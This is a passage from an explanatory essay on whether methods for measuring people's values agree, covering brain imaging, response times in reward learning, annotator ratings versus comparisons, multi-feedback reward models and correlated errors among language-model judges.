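Brain activity was related to behaviour within a task but not across tasks. Even within a task, the relation for the nucleus accumbens had the opposite sign from the one expected. Insula activity during the balloon game did not predict how people gambled, so a researcher who scanned them only during the gambles might have wrongly concluded that the insula shows how much people dislike risk.

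Behaviour did not carry over from one task to the other either. People who pumped the balloons more accepted slightly fewer gambles (r = −.16), which could be due to chance. Yet people behaved consistently within each task: the first and second halves correlated at .62 for the balloons and .84 for the gambles.

Tisdall and colleagues also compared the brain measures with eight factors from the participants' earlier answers and choices, including the general factor of risk preference. The 48 correlations averaged about zero and ranged from −.21 to .23, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Some changed sign from one task to the other. People who described themselves as taking more financial risks had more activity in the anterior cingulate during the balloon game (.23) but less during the gambles (−.18).

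### How much of this is noise?

Brain activity during a task is hard to measure repeatably in individuals. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, pooled 90 experiments in which people did the same task in the scanner more than once. The average test-retest reliability was .40 in the 77 experiments that reported every value calculated and .71 in the 13 that reported only the higher values, so selective reporting can make the method look much more reliable than it is.

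The experiments used many scanners and tasks, some of them old, so Elliott and colleagues also analysed two newer data sets. In the regions that each task was designed to activate, reliability averaged .25 for 45 people who did seven tasks and .31 for 20 people who did four. These samples are too small for firm conclusions about any one task. *The YOUth cohort study* found somewhat better averages, from .44 to .64 in two tasks. Behaviour on one of those tasks had a reliability of .85, while the matching brain measures reached only .44 and .52.

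Elliott and colleagues attribute the problem to the tasks, which researchers designed to produce the same response in everyone. Like many psychological experiments, these tasks therefore don't distinguish reliably between individuals. The scanner is not the main problem, since the same machines measure the overall thickness and surface area of the cortex with reliabilities above .9.

Such noise could account for some of what Tisdall and colleagues found, but probably not all. If both brain measures had a reliability of .25, they would correlate at only .25 even if they measured the same attribute. The .22 for the nucleus accumbens is close to that limit. Noise is unlikely to explain the negative correlations for the other two regions, which are much further below the limit, unless the two tasks engage those regions differently in the same person.

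The lack of correlation with self-reports is less conclusive. If nucleus accumbens activity truly correlated at .30 with the general factor of risk preference, reliabilities of .40 and .85 would reduce the observed correlation to about .17. A study of 116 people would detect that only about one time in five at Tisdall and colleagues' strict threshold. Elliott and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a correlation of .30 with a brain measure of average reliability takes more than 214 people, even if the other measure is perfectly reliable. The median study of this kind has about 28 participants.

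### Brain structure

A more stable brain measure might do better. In *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components*, Tisdall, MacNiven and colleagues (2024) examined the nerve fibre bundles leading to the nucleus accumbens in 125 people from the same project. They estimated how coherent the fibres are from how water diffuses along them, a measure that earlier studies had found moderately to very reliable.

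The researchers registered five predictions in advance, and both of those about impulsivity held. More impulsive people had more coherent fibres from the amygdala and less coherent fibres from a region of the midbrain that supplies dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. The amygdala result only just passed, with an association along 32 consecutive points of the bundle when the test required 31. Together with age, sex and the number of fibres traced, the two bundles accounted for about 8% of the variation in impulsivity. Even this figure is probably too high, because the researchers calculated it from the stretches of fibre where they had already found an association.

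None of the three predictions about the general factor held, and two of the observed trends were the opposite of what was predicted. With 125 people, the study could have missed weak links, but noise in the brain measure is a less convincing explanation here than it is for measures of brain activity.

The positive results are also narrow. The impulsivity factor is based on a single questionnaire, so the study links fibre structure only to how people describe their impulsiveness. Other measures of impulsiveness might give different results. Even reliable measurements of brain structure can't show how much the householder values a particular camera, since her fibres are the same whether the camera stores video at home or sends it away.

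### Choosing what one expects to feel good

Researchers can ask people how they feel about a specific decision without using a scanner. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, described pairs of options to survey respondents and asked both questions in the title. One pair compared a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night with a job that paid $140,000 and allowed six. Across the scenarios, about 83% of the time, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier.

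The exceptions followed a pattern. More people chose the better-paid job than thought it would make them happier. Among people with the same expectations about their own happiness, choices also depended on what they expected for their sense of purpose, their control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status. Someone might take the tiring job to pay for her children's education, knowing she will enjoy her days less. Her choice and her forecast can both be accurate even though they disagree, because she cares about more than her own happiness.

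The 83% may overstate how well feelings track real choices, because the choices were hypothetical and someone who has just said which option would make her happier may want to seem consistent. The study also compared choices with expected happiness, and people can be wrong about how they will feel. The assistant would have to ask the householder after she had lived with her purchases to find out whether they make her happy.

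### Wanting and liking

People's choices may not match their feelings, even when they report those feelings accurately and at the right time. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking", the pleasure of having a reward, from "wanting", the pull of a reward or a reminder of it on behaviour. He argues that partly separate brain systems produce the two.

Much of the evidence comes from rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do. After researchers destroyed almost all the dopamine in parts of their brains, rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips as usual when researchers put sugar in their mouths. Electrically stimulating another part of the brain made rats eat much more, but they showed no more signs of enjoying it. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson argue that in addiction,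 too, a drug and the sights associated with it trigger a stronger desire with repeated use, while the pleasure stays the same or declines.

If Berridge is right, a low correlation between what people choose and what they enjoy need not mean that either measure is faulty. In a multitrait–multimethod matrix, the two would measure different traits, and discriminant validity would require that they not correlate too highly.

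We could use this explanation to dismiss any disagreement, so it needs its own test. "Wanting" responds strongly to reminders. Suppose the householder buys crisps on 30% of her visits to an online shop when the page has no picture of them and on 60% when it does, but rates them 4 out of 10 after eating them in both cases. That would fit a change in wanting without a change in liking. If her purchases and ratings disagreed equally often with and without the picture, the theory would give us less reason to dismiss the disagreement.

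The distinction also doesn't determine which of the two is her value. "Wanting" in Berridge's sense is a pull that a person may regret or try to resist, so it can differ from her considered judgment as well as from her pleasure. An assistant that learns from clicks may be learning mostly about this kind of wanting.

### Response time in reward learning

Response time is the easiest of these measures to collect, since software can record it with every choice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI systems on people's comparisons of their outputs. A comparison shows which of two outputs someone prefers but not by how much, and response time could help estimate the strength of that preference.

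*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses faster decisions as a sign of stronger preferences. Because some people are quick in general, the method compares times only within a group of similar decisions, such as those by one person. It uses only the order of the times, so a one-second decision counts as showing a stronger preference than a four-second one, but not a preference four times as strong.

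Suppose the householder picks the private camera over a cheaper one in one second and a refurbished laptop over a new one in four. Let s₁ and s₂ be the reward gaps that a model assigns to the camera choice and the laptop choice. ResponseRank gives her choices and their order in time the probability

P = exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1] × exp(s₂) / [exp(s₂) + 1]

The 1 represents a gap of zero, and ranking it below both choices pushes both gaps to be positive. P is .49 when the gap is 2 for the camera and 1 for the laptop, and .22 when the gaps are swapped. The standard method ignores time and gives .64 in both cases. When a group has only one decision, ResponseRank reduces to the noisy choice rule with β = 1.

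The evidence that this works with response times comes from simulations. Kaufmann and colleagues generated choices and times from known reward functions, and ResponseRank matched the standard method's results using 61 to 83% of the data. They could also check how well it recovered the sizes of the reward gaps, because the true gaps were known.

Response times did not help with real people in MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI-written answers, with four judgments per comparison. The researchers grouped the times by worker and text length, but the resulting model did poorly. They suggest the times were misleading because workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it. A simpler task might give more useful times, but this has not been shown.

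Agreement among the four workers was a better signal than time. Using it raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over the standard method. Using the workers' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which could be chance. But agreement doesn't measure how strongly people feel, since four workers may all slightly prefer the same answer, while two who care intensely may disagree. It can show which answers are widely preferred, but not how much one householder cares about privacy.

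The assistant's developers could test whether response times reflect how firm the householder's preferences are by having her make the same forty product comparisons twice, a month apart. If she reversed 5% of her quick decisions and 25% of her slow ones, slower responses would suggest less firm preferences. If she reversed both equally often, she might have been slow only because the descriptions were long or someone had interrupted her.

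### Why bodily measures can't act as referee

When choices and reports conflict, a bodily measure looks like a natural tiebreaker because it is harder to fake. For example, people can't easily control their pupil size to make a good impression. Being hard to fake is an advantage in the three-method calculation, which assumes that the methods' errors are unrelated.

A weak third method adds little precision, however. Suppose the true loadings are 0.6 for choices, 0.7 for reports and 0.2 for a bodily measure. Choices then correlate .42 with reports and .12 with the bodily measure, and reports correlate .14 with the bodily measure. These correlations give the correct value for the trait's share of the variance in choice scores, .42 × .12 / .14 = .36. But in a sample of 200, the .14 could easily come out as .07 or .21, which would change the estimate to .72 or .24.

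Researchers also learn what a bodily signal means by comparing it with choices, reports or known rewards. They connect the nucleus accumbens with reward partly because it responds when people win money. When Tisdall and colleagues found lower activity there in people who took more risks, they cited earlier work suggesting that people whose reward regions respond weakly may take risks to compensate, rather than concluding that the risk-takers secretly disliked risk. The compensation explanation may be correct, but if either high or low activity can go with an appetite for risk, researchers can't use a scan to show that someone's choices misrepresent how she feels about risk.

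The same dependence affects estimates of how much a person values something. For the householder in the earlier example, home storage is worth 20 dollars judging by her choices, but she says 35. Her pupils widen when she sees the camera, but pupil size isn't measured in dollars. To convert it, the assistant could measure how her pupils respond to other products and match those responses to the products' dollar values. Its estimate for the camera will tend towards 20 dollars if it takes those values from her purchases, and towards 35 if it takes them from her stated prices.

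## Do values that AI systems learn from people pass these tests?

Researchers have tested few of these values, and the results so far are weak. When people judged the same AI-written answers in two ways, the two sets of judgments agreed only slightly more often than chance. Systems that combine several kinds of feedback do better, but the main evidence comes from simulations in which all the feedback reflects the same reward function.

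Developers often train chatbots on the judgments of annotators, people they pay to assess a model's answers. They use these judgments to build a reward model, which predicts how annotators would judge a new answer. Annotators may rate each answer separately or say which of two is better. In a multitrait–multimethod matrix, rating and comparing would be two methods for measuring how good people think an answer is.

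### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, checked whether ratings of single answers agree with direct comparisons. They used 500 pairs of answers written by a small language model. Thirteen annotators rated answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw both answers in a pair side by side and picked the better one or called them equal. Four annotators judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three of them.

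They then used the ratings to rank the two answers in each pair. If one answer got a 5 and the other a 4, the first ranks higher. If both got a 5, they tie. A pair counts as consistent if the ratings and comparisons give the same result, including a tie. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination of results.

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
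|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: first better | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: second better | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two methods gave consistent results for 40.6% of pairs, shown on the diagonal. Most of the other pairs conflict only mildly, with one method giving a tie and the other a winner (45% of all pairs). The methods gave opposite winners in only 14% of all pairs. When both gave a winner, it was the same answer about two times in three.

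Still, 40.6% is low. Ratings and comparisons would agree on 33% of pairs if they were unrelated but each kept its own share of ties and wins.

Differences between annotators could account for much of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons, because no annotator did both. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others. They gave half a point when only one of the two was a tie, and the average score was 62.7%. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agree at 40.6 + 45/2 = 63%. People who used different methods agreed about as well as people who used the same one. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because ratings and comparisons each pooled three annotators, which should have reduced the noise and raised their agreement. The method may thus have had some effect, but it probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

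A language model can give both kinds of judgment, which removes differences between annotators. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge 42,000 pairs both ways, and its two judgments agreed for 42% of them, compared with 38% expected by chance. They asked for each comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers, and recorded a tie if the model's choice changed, so part of the inconsistency reflects sensitivity to order. GPT-4 did better, at 50%. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about newer ones.

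When Bansal and colleagues replaced comparisons with ratings from 1 to 7 for two answers shown together, the resulting order still differed from the order given by separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing a second answer may change what annotators pay attention to, even if they still respond with a number.

The researchers asked some annotators to explain their judgments. In one case, annotators who compared two answers preferred the one with more information and found the other dull, while those who rated the answers separately marked the fuller one down for being dense and not following the instructions. The abstract describes the opposite pattern, with raters favouring dense answers, so these explanations don't establish a general rule. There is clearer numerical evidence that conflicts were more common when the two answers were close in quality. Noise would also produce this pattern,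 as it may have in the kidney study.

Whether people rated or compared answers also affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each model then picked the best of 64 answers to new instructions, and people judged the picks against answers from an older model. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the ratings-trained model's picks won 39.2%, and randomly chosen answers won 33.9%. When people rated answers, the two reward models improved on random choice by 4.3 and 5.0 percentage points, a difference too small to tell them apart with 553 instructions.

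A developer who evaluated the systems by comparison would therefore prefer to train on comparisons, but one who evaluated them by rating would see no clear difference. The advantage appeared only when training and evaluation used the same method, as we would expect if method variance had entered the reward model.

### Would the same annotator give the same judgment again?

Asking the same person for a second judgment also removes differences between annotators. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have worked on combining judgments without first checking whether the judgments express preferences. They sort responses into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, genuine preferences (settled or not) and measurement artefacts, such as those caused by misreading the answer or the scale.

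One proposal is to ask annotators the same question again later, reword it, change the order of the options, and check whether answers to related questions fit together. On a 100-point scale, answers that differ by up to 15 points count as consistent. Under this proposal, changes over time would suggest non-attitudes, and changes with wording would suggest constructed preferences. But as Converse's political questions showed, someone who contradicts herself may have a weak opinion. Consistency also doesn't prove that a judgment is valid. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, which is a failure of measurement invariance.

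Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in PRISM, a data set of people's scores for chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical answers to identical prompts at least 15 points apart, and sorted the cases by hand.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example of conflicting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
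| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's sentence: 91 and 50 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The sorting relied heavily on the content of the answers. If the researchers could not think of a preference that someone might have about a greeting, they usually classed conflicting scores for it as a non-attitude. All 18 cases involving greetings and other generic remarks fell into that category. The other seven non-attitudes concerned factual questions, so none concerned values. An annotator might also have given conflicting scores because she moved the slider carelessly or compared the greeting with other answers she had just read. These explanations can't be ruled out from the scores alone, and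 Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe what annotators were thinking.

The 44 cases also don't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. In a broader count of similar prompts judged by the same person in PRISM, scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. But the chatbot's answers weren't identical in about half of those 136 pairs, so the annotators may have had good reason to score them differently. An appendix gives a much higher rate, 55% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold and doesn't explain the difference.

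PluriHarms, the other data set, contains ratings of how harmful it would be for an AI system to comply with various requests. One hundred annotators rated seven pairs of similar requests, which gave 673 usable pairs of ratings. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of them (36%). However, the researchers themselves concluded that one request was more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. About 106 of the 240 differences came from people who rated the more harmful request higher, as the researchers thought they should.

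The three remaining pairs are a better test, because the researchers considered the two requests equivalent:

| What the two requests asked about | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

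The two wordings about the app received almost the same average rating, although more than a fifth of annotators rated them very differently. Those differences went in both directions, which could result from noise or from people reading the requests differently. For the reactor, one wording also raised the average by 15 points, a bias that hiring more annotators wouldn't remove. It is an error only if the two requests are equivalent. One mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned maximising power output, which some people could reasonably consider less worrying.

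### Dropping the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the final labels. They report in their abstract that removing these annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

Annotators whose inconsistency was below the median rated requests 13.2 points more harmful than those above it. If the two groups are the same size, dropping the less consistent half would raise the average rating by half of this, or 6.6 points.

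The 18.6% comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took each panel's majority view. Small panels are common in AI training, but their majority views are unstable. If 55% of annotators consider a request harmful, two panels drawn from the same group will disagree 48% of the time, so the researchers repeated the draws. In an appendix, they count 17 requests whose label changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

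The larger problem is how they measured inconsistency. It was not the rate at which annotators contradicted themselves on repeated or reworded requests. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance of the same number of her ratings drawn at random

An inconsistency well below 1 means that an annotator rates requests within a theme more alike than requests in general. Suppose two annotators each rate five privacy requests that range from harmless to dangerous, and a random sample of either annotator's ratings has a variance of 900. The first annotator rates the privacy requests 90, 95, 95, 95 and 100. These ratings have a variance of 10, so her inconsistency is about .01. The second rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which gives a variance of 800 and an inconsistency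 of about .89. The second annotator is unreliable by this measure, although she may be the only one who noticed the differences between the requests.

This could also explain why annotators who scored as more consistent gave higher harm ratings (r = −.65 between inconsistency and average harm). Someone who considers every request in a theme very harmful will rate them all near 100, which leaves little room for variation. Filtering out inconsistent annotators could then remove people who judge each request individually and keep those who consider the whole theme very harmful.

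The researchers' statistical model provides further evidence that the measure reflects the requests as well as the people. Themes accounted for about half of the variation in inconsistency that the model attributed to its random terms, while stable differences between annotators accounted for only about a ninth. Annotators' age, education, politics and other characteristics barely predicted inconsistency, so developers couldn't easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

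Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that inattention could explain many conflicting scores. They reply that inconsistencies remain among annotators who pass attention checks, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. Another objection is that a better model of noise could handle the problem without dropping anyone. They answer that such a model would still treat a response with no preference behind it as a noisy preference. They concede that one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, that they used only seven pairs, and that nobody yet knows whether filtering would produce better reward models.

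They recommend repeating 5 to 8% of items for each annotator, with at least 20 other items in between. For a project with 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 cost. This would catch only the most erratic annotators. If an annotator gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeated items, her observed consistency is 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 60 to 95%.

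### Learning one reward from several kinds of feedback

An AI system can also learn from more than one kind of judgment. The householder might rate her assistant's purchases, choose between two products, do some of the shopping herself or cancel an order. If these all reflect the same values, the system should learn more from all of them together than from any one alone.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, studied six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, such as walking robots and motorway driving. They generated all the feedback by computer from the environment's true reward:

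- **Ratings** divide the total reward of a stretch of behaviour into ten levels.
- **Comparisons** pick the stretch with the higher reward.
- **Demonstrations** come from an expert program trained on the true reward.
- **Corrections** replace a poor stretch with a better one by the expert.
- **Descriptions** give the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions.
- **Descriptive preferences** say which of two such groups has the higher reward.

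The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, then trained agents to maximise the predicted reward. No kind of feedback was best in every environment, though the two based on descriptions generally did well. The researchers also combined the reward models by averaging their predictions, and one version gave more weight to less uncertain predictions. The combination matched the best single kind in one environment but did no better than the average single kind in another.

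Metz and colleagues knew the true reward, so they could check how closely each learned reward function matched it. The closeness of the match poorly predicted how well an agent performed. With a simulated humanoid, an agent trained on demonstrations performed almost as well as the expert, although its reward function correlated weakly with the true one. With a four-legged robot, the correlation was high but the agent performed poorly.

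Suppose the householder's assistant estimates the value of 99 products correctly but greatly overestimates a hundredth. Its estimates may still correlate highly with the true values, but if it buys whichever product scores highest, it will buy the hundredth every time. Conversely, it can misjudge most products and still shop well if it ranks the best one first.

Another weakness of averaging separate reward models is that their scales may differ. If one model scores products from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, the second will dominate the average. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by estimating a single reward function from all the feedback at once. For each kind of feedback, it specifies how likely a response would be if a given reward function were correct.

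For comparisons, it uses the noisy choice rule from inverse reinforcement learning. For demonstrations, it applies a similar rule to each step, taking later rewards into account. For ratings, it assumes that people divide the range of rewards at certain cut-off points:

P(rating = k) = F(cₖ − R) − F(cₖ₋₁ − R)

Here R is the reward, cₖ is the cut-off between ratings k and k + 1, and F(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Suppose the householder's cut-off for the top rating is 2. A purchase with a reward of 3 then gets the top rating with probability 1 − F(2 − 3) = .73. If she were a stricter rater with a cut-off of 4, the same purchase would get the top rating with probability .27. The method can therefore allow for a general habit of rating high or low without changing its estimate of what she values.

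The fourth kind of feedback is stopping the agent, which becomes more likely as its mistakes accumulate. In a simple version that counts early and late mistakes equally, the probability of a stop at a given moment is

1 − exp(−λ × total loss so far)

where λ says how quickly the person loses patience. With λ = 0.5, the householder would cancel an order with probability .39 if the assistant's choices had already cost her 1 unit of reward, and .78 if they had cost her 3.

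Baur and colleagues then combine the evidence by Bayes' rule:

p(R | all feedback) ∝ p(R) × p(comparisons | R) × p(demonstrations | R) × p(ratings | R) × p(stops | R)

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the kinds of feedback are independent once the reward is known. The three-method calculation relies on a similar assumption, that the methods' errors are unrelated. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds on whether the householder cares more about privacy or about saving, and her ratings and her comparisons each favour privacy by 4 to 1. If their errors are independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. If both contain the same error, perhaps because she wants to seem careful with her data, the comparisons add nothing and the odds remain 4 to 1, or 80%.

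The formula can also make the assistant more certain when the methods conflict. Suppose a householder's choices imply that home storage is worth 20 dollars to them, but their stated price is 35, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 dollars. If the assistant treats both as unbiased measures of one value and has no other information, it will estimate 27.50 dollars with a standard error of 3.50, even though neither method supports that figure. Baur and colleagues' method could include a bias for each kind of feedback, but someone would have to specify it, and the data might not distinguish the bias from the reward.

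### What the simulations test

Baur and colleagues tested their method in six simulated environments, with feedback generated from the true reward. On their scale, an agent that acts at random scores 0 and one trained on the true reward scores about 100. Combining all four kinds of feedback gave the best or nearly the best result in four environments. In one grid-based game, the combination scored 95.3, compared with 46.5 for demonstrations alone and 47.3 for averaging separately trained reward models. But in a spacecraft-landing game, demonstrations alone scored 115.7 and the combination 93.5.

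Some of these gains could come from having more feedback rather than more kinds of it. When the researchers kept the total amount of feedback fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind in the environments with continuous movement, but in the grid-based games, one informative kind often did better than a mixture.

The researchers built the simulated data so that every method in the matrix measures the same trait. The results therefore show that the algorithm can recover a reward function that lies behind all the feedback, but they can't show that human feedback has one.

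Baur and colleagues came closer to testing a faulty method by corrupting one kind of feedback at a time so that it no longer matched the algorithm's assumptions, for example by making the comparisons noisier than assumed. With faulty comparisons, ratings or stops, the combination kept at least 90% of its performance in the two environments they report in detail. With faulty demonstrations, it kept only 38 to 50%. The algorithm can therefore compensate for some faults, but not when they affect the evidence it relies on most.

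Even the corrupted feedback came from a single true reward function, with noise added. People's ratings might instead reflect what they think they ought to like, while their choices reflect what they find tempting. The two types of feedback would then be about different reward functions. Both research teams leave human feedback to future work, and Baur and colleagues mention that people's judgments may be biased, inconsistent or dependent on context.

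Mehta and Losey have combined demonstrations, corrections and preferences from people physically interacting with robots. If the combination helps a robot do its task, that is evidence that it is useful. To test convergent validity, researchers would also have to learn a separate reward function from each kind of feedback from the same people, then check whether the functions agree on new cases. Bansal and colleagues' human data allow a limited check of this kind for ratings and comparisons, and agreement was weak even though the annotators judged the same answers.

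### Inferring values from conversations

An assistant could estimate the householder's values from their conversations, without asking her for feedback. In 2024, researchers proposed generative psychometrics, in which a language model breaks a person's writing into short statements and judges which values each one supports or opposes. This extends the idea behind Liscio and colleagues' analysis of written reasons to text written for purposes other than explaining a choice.

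In Yun, Su and Wang (2026), twenty people chatted with an AI system for a month and filled in a 57-item value questionnaire. The system's estimates of their values agreed moderately with their answers, but were higher for self-direction and lower for tradition.

With so few people, the strength of the agreement is very uncertain. If 20 people's scores for one value correlated at .50 across the two methods, the true correlation could plausibly be from about .07 to .77.

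The two errors would also add up in a decision, because self-direction and tradition conflict on Schwartz's circle. Suppose the householder rates both at 4, but the system puts self-direction at 5 and tradition at 3. Each estimate is off by only 1 point, but an assistant using them to help her decide whether to move abroad or stay near her parents would assume a gap of 2 points where she reports none. The topics people discuss with a chatbot may cause such errors. Someone may ask for advice on changing careers but never mention the religious festival she celebrates every year, because she needs no help with it.

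Agreement between the system's profile and a person's own can be misleading, because many people have similar priorities. Suppose half of the variation in each person's ratings across values comes from a pattern that everyone shares, such as rating kindness above power. A system that ignored the conversations and gave everyone this average pattern would correlate at .71 with each person's answers. To show that the system had learned something about the householder, its profile of her would have to match her answers better than it matched other people's.

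Thirteen of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. This is evidence that they found the system persuasive, not that it was accurate. A profile may seem right because it is flattering or would fit almost anyone, and a good explanation can make a wrong conclusion sound plausible.

Researchers could test this by showing each participant her own profile and another participant's, without saying which is which. If 13 of 20 people picked their own, that would be weak evidence, since guessing would produce at least 13 correct choices about 13% of the time. If 18 did, guessing would be a very unlikely explanation. The profiles would have to leave out details such as jobs and family members, or people could recognise themselves even if the system had inferred nothing correct about their values.

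## When can methods agree and all be wrong?

Methods can agree and all be wrong when they share an error, because a shared error raises the correlation between two methods just as measuring the same trait does. The three-method calculation, which works out the trait's contribution from the correlations alone, assumes that the methods' errors are unrelated. If they are related, the calculation can rank the best method last.

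### The calculation with a shared error

Suppose again that choices, rankings and considered judgments measure householders' concern for privacy with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Without shared error, choices correlate .48 with rankings and .40 with judgments, and rankings correlate .30 with judgments. Now suppose some householders like to seem careful with their data, which affects how they rank privacy and what they tell an interviewer, but not what they buy in private. If this adds a covariance of 0.2 between the errors in rankings and judgments, the correlation between the two methods rises from .30 to .50.

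The developers see only the three correlations, and calculate how much of each method's variance comes from the trait:

| | Calculation | Estimated share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | .48 × .40 / .50 | .38 | .64 |
| Rankings | .48 × .50 / .40 | .60 | .36 |
| Judgments | .40 × .50 / .48 | .42 | .25 |

The shared error makes one correlation 1.67 times as large as it should be. That correlation is in the denominator of the formula for choices and in the numerator for the other two methods, so the calculation divides the true share for choices by 1.67 and multiplies the other two shares by 1.67. An error covariance just above 0.10 is enough to make rankings look better than choices, and one just above 0.18 puts choices last.

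The developers would see no sign of the error in these results. All three shares are possible values, and loadings of .62, .77 and .65 reproduce the correlations. A larger sample would make the figures more precise but still wrong. If the developers then gave more weight to rankings and judgments, their assistant would rely more on the two methods that contain the error.

A fourth method could show that some methods share an error without showing which ones. Suppose relatives also rate each householder's concern for privacy, with a loading of 0.7 and unrelated errors. Their ratings correlate .56 with choices, .42 with rankings and .35 with judgments. As before, if no methods share an error, the three products of correlations between non-overlapping pairs of methods should be equal. Two are .17, but the product of the choices–relatives correlation (.56) and the rankings–judgments correlation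 (.50) is .28. Either rankings and judgments share an error, or choices and relatives' ratings do. Both explanations fit all six correlations, and under the second, the trait really does account for only 38% of the variance in choices.

### Respectable answers and shared misunderstandings

Social desirability can affect any method in which people know that someone will see the result, including purchases. If visitors can see which doorbell camera a householder owns, the wish to seem careful may affect her choices too. Suppose this wish adds covariances of 0.15 between choices and rankings and 0.12 between choices and judgments. The estimated share for choices is then .66, which happens to be close to the true value, while the estimate for rankings is still .61, although the true value is .36.

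Similarly, a misunderstanding can affect several methods at once. Suppose a cheap camera is labelled "encrypted", and the householder thinks this means that the maker can't watch her videos, when in fact the maker holds the key. She buys the camera, and when her assistant asks her to reconsider, she says that home storage isn't worth the extra money. Her choice and her considered judgment both suggest that she cares little about privacy, but both rest on the same false belief. More reflection won't help unless someone corrects that belief.

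If every householder has this belief, it may not raise any correlation, because a bias that affects everyone equally does not change correlations. But it lowers both methods' estimates of the average price people will pay for home storage. The developers might find an average of 2 dollars from both choices and judgments and be reassured, even though householders who understood the label would pay 20.

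### Preferences adapted to poor circumstances

People may also come to want less because they can't have more. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He distinguishes this adaptation, which happens without the person noticing, from deliberately trying to want what is within reach.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum apply the idea to poverty and oppression. Sen cites a 1944 survey in Bengal, a year after a famine, in which almost half the widowers but only about one widow in forty said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen considered the widows the more deprived group, so he did not conclude that they were healthier. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in an Indian village without clean water who apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government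 programme encouraged them to question it.

Suppose the householder has always lived with relatives who read her messages, and she no longer expects privacy. She buys the cheap camera, ranks privacy low, stands by this on reflection, and doesn't sweat at news of a data leak. All four families of method agree that she places little value on privacy. Adding a fifth would not help, because her preference had adapted to her circumstances before any method measured it.

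Whether the estimate is wrong depends on how the assistant interprets it. The estimate may accurately predict her next purchase and still be a poor guide to what is good for her, or to what she would want if she had ever lived alone. If the assistant concludes that she doesn't mind her relatives reading her messages and forwards them, it treats her lack of options as consent.

But adaptation can also be healthy. Nussbaum accepts that someone who gives up a hopeless ambition may be better off. An assistant that overrode every preference shaped by circumstances would also have few preferences left to follow. The developers would need to judge which circumstances distort preferences, and they can't do that from correlations among the householder's answers.

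### Several language models as judges

Developers often use language models to judge which of two answers is better, and they use several models hoping that the models' mistakes will differ. If three models from different companies are given the householder's messages and all classify her as valuing privacy, the developers may count this as three methods agreeing.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random wrong answers. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Tempting wrong options may explain some of the matches, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026)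 compares agreement on each question with the level predicted from other models' answers.

Researchers can convert the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

equivalent number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]
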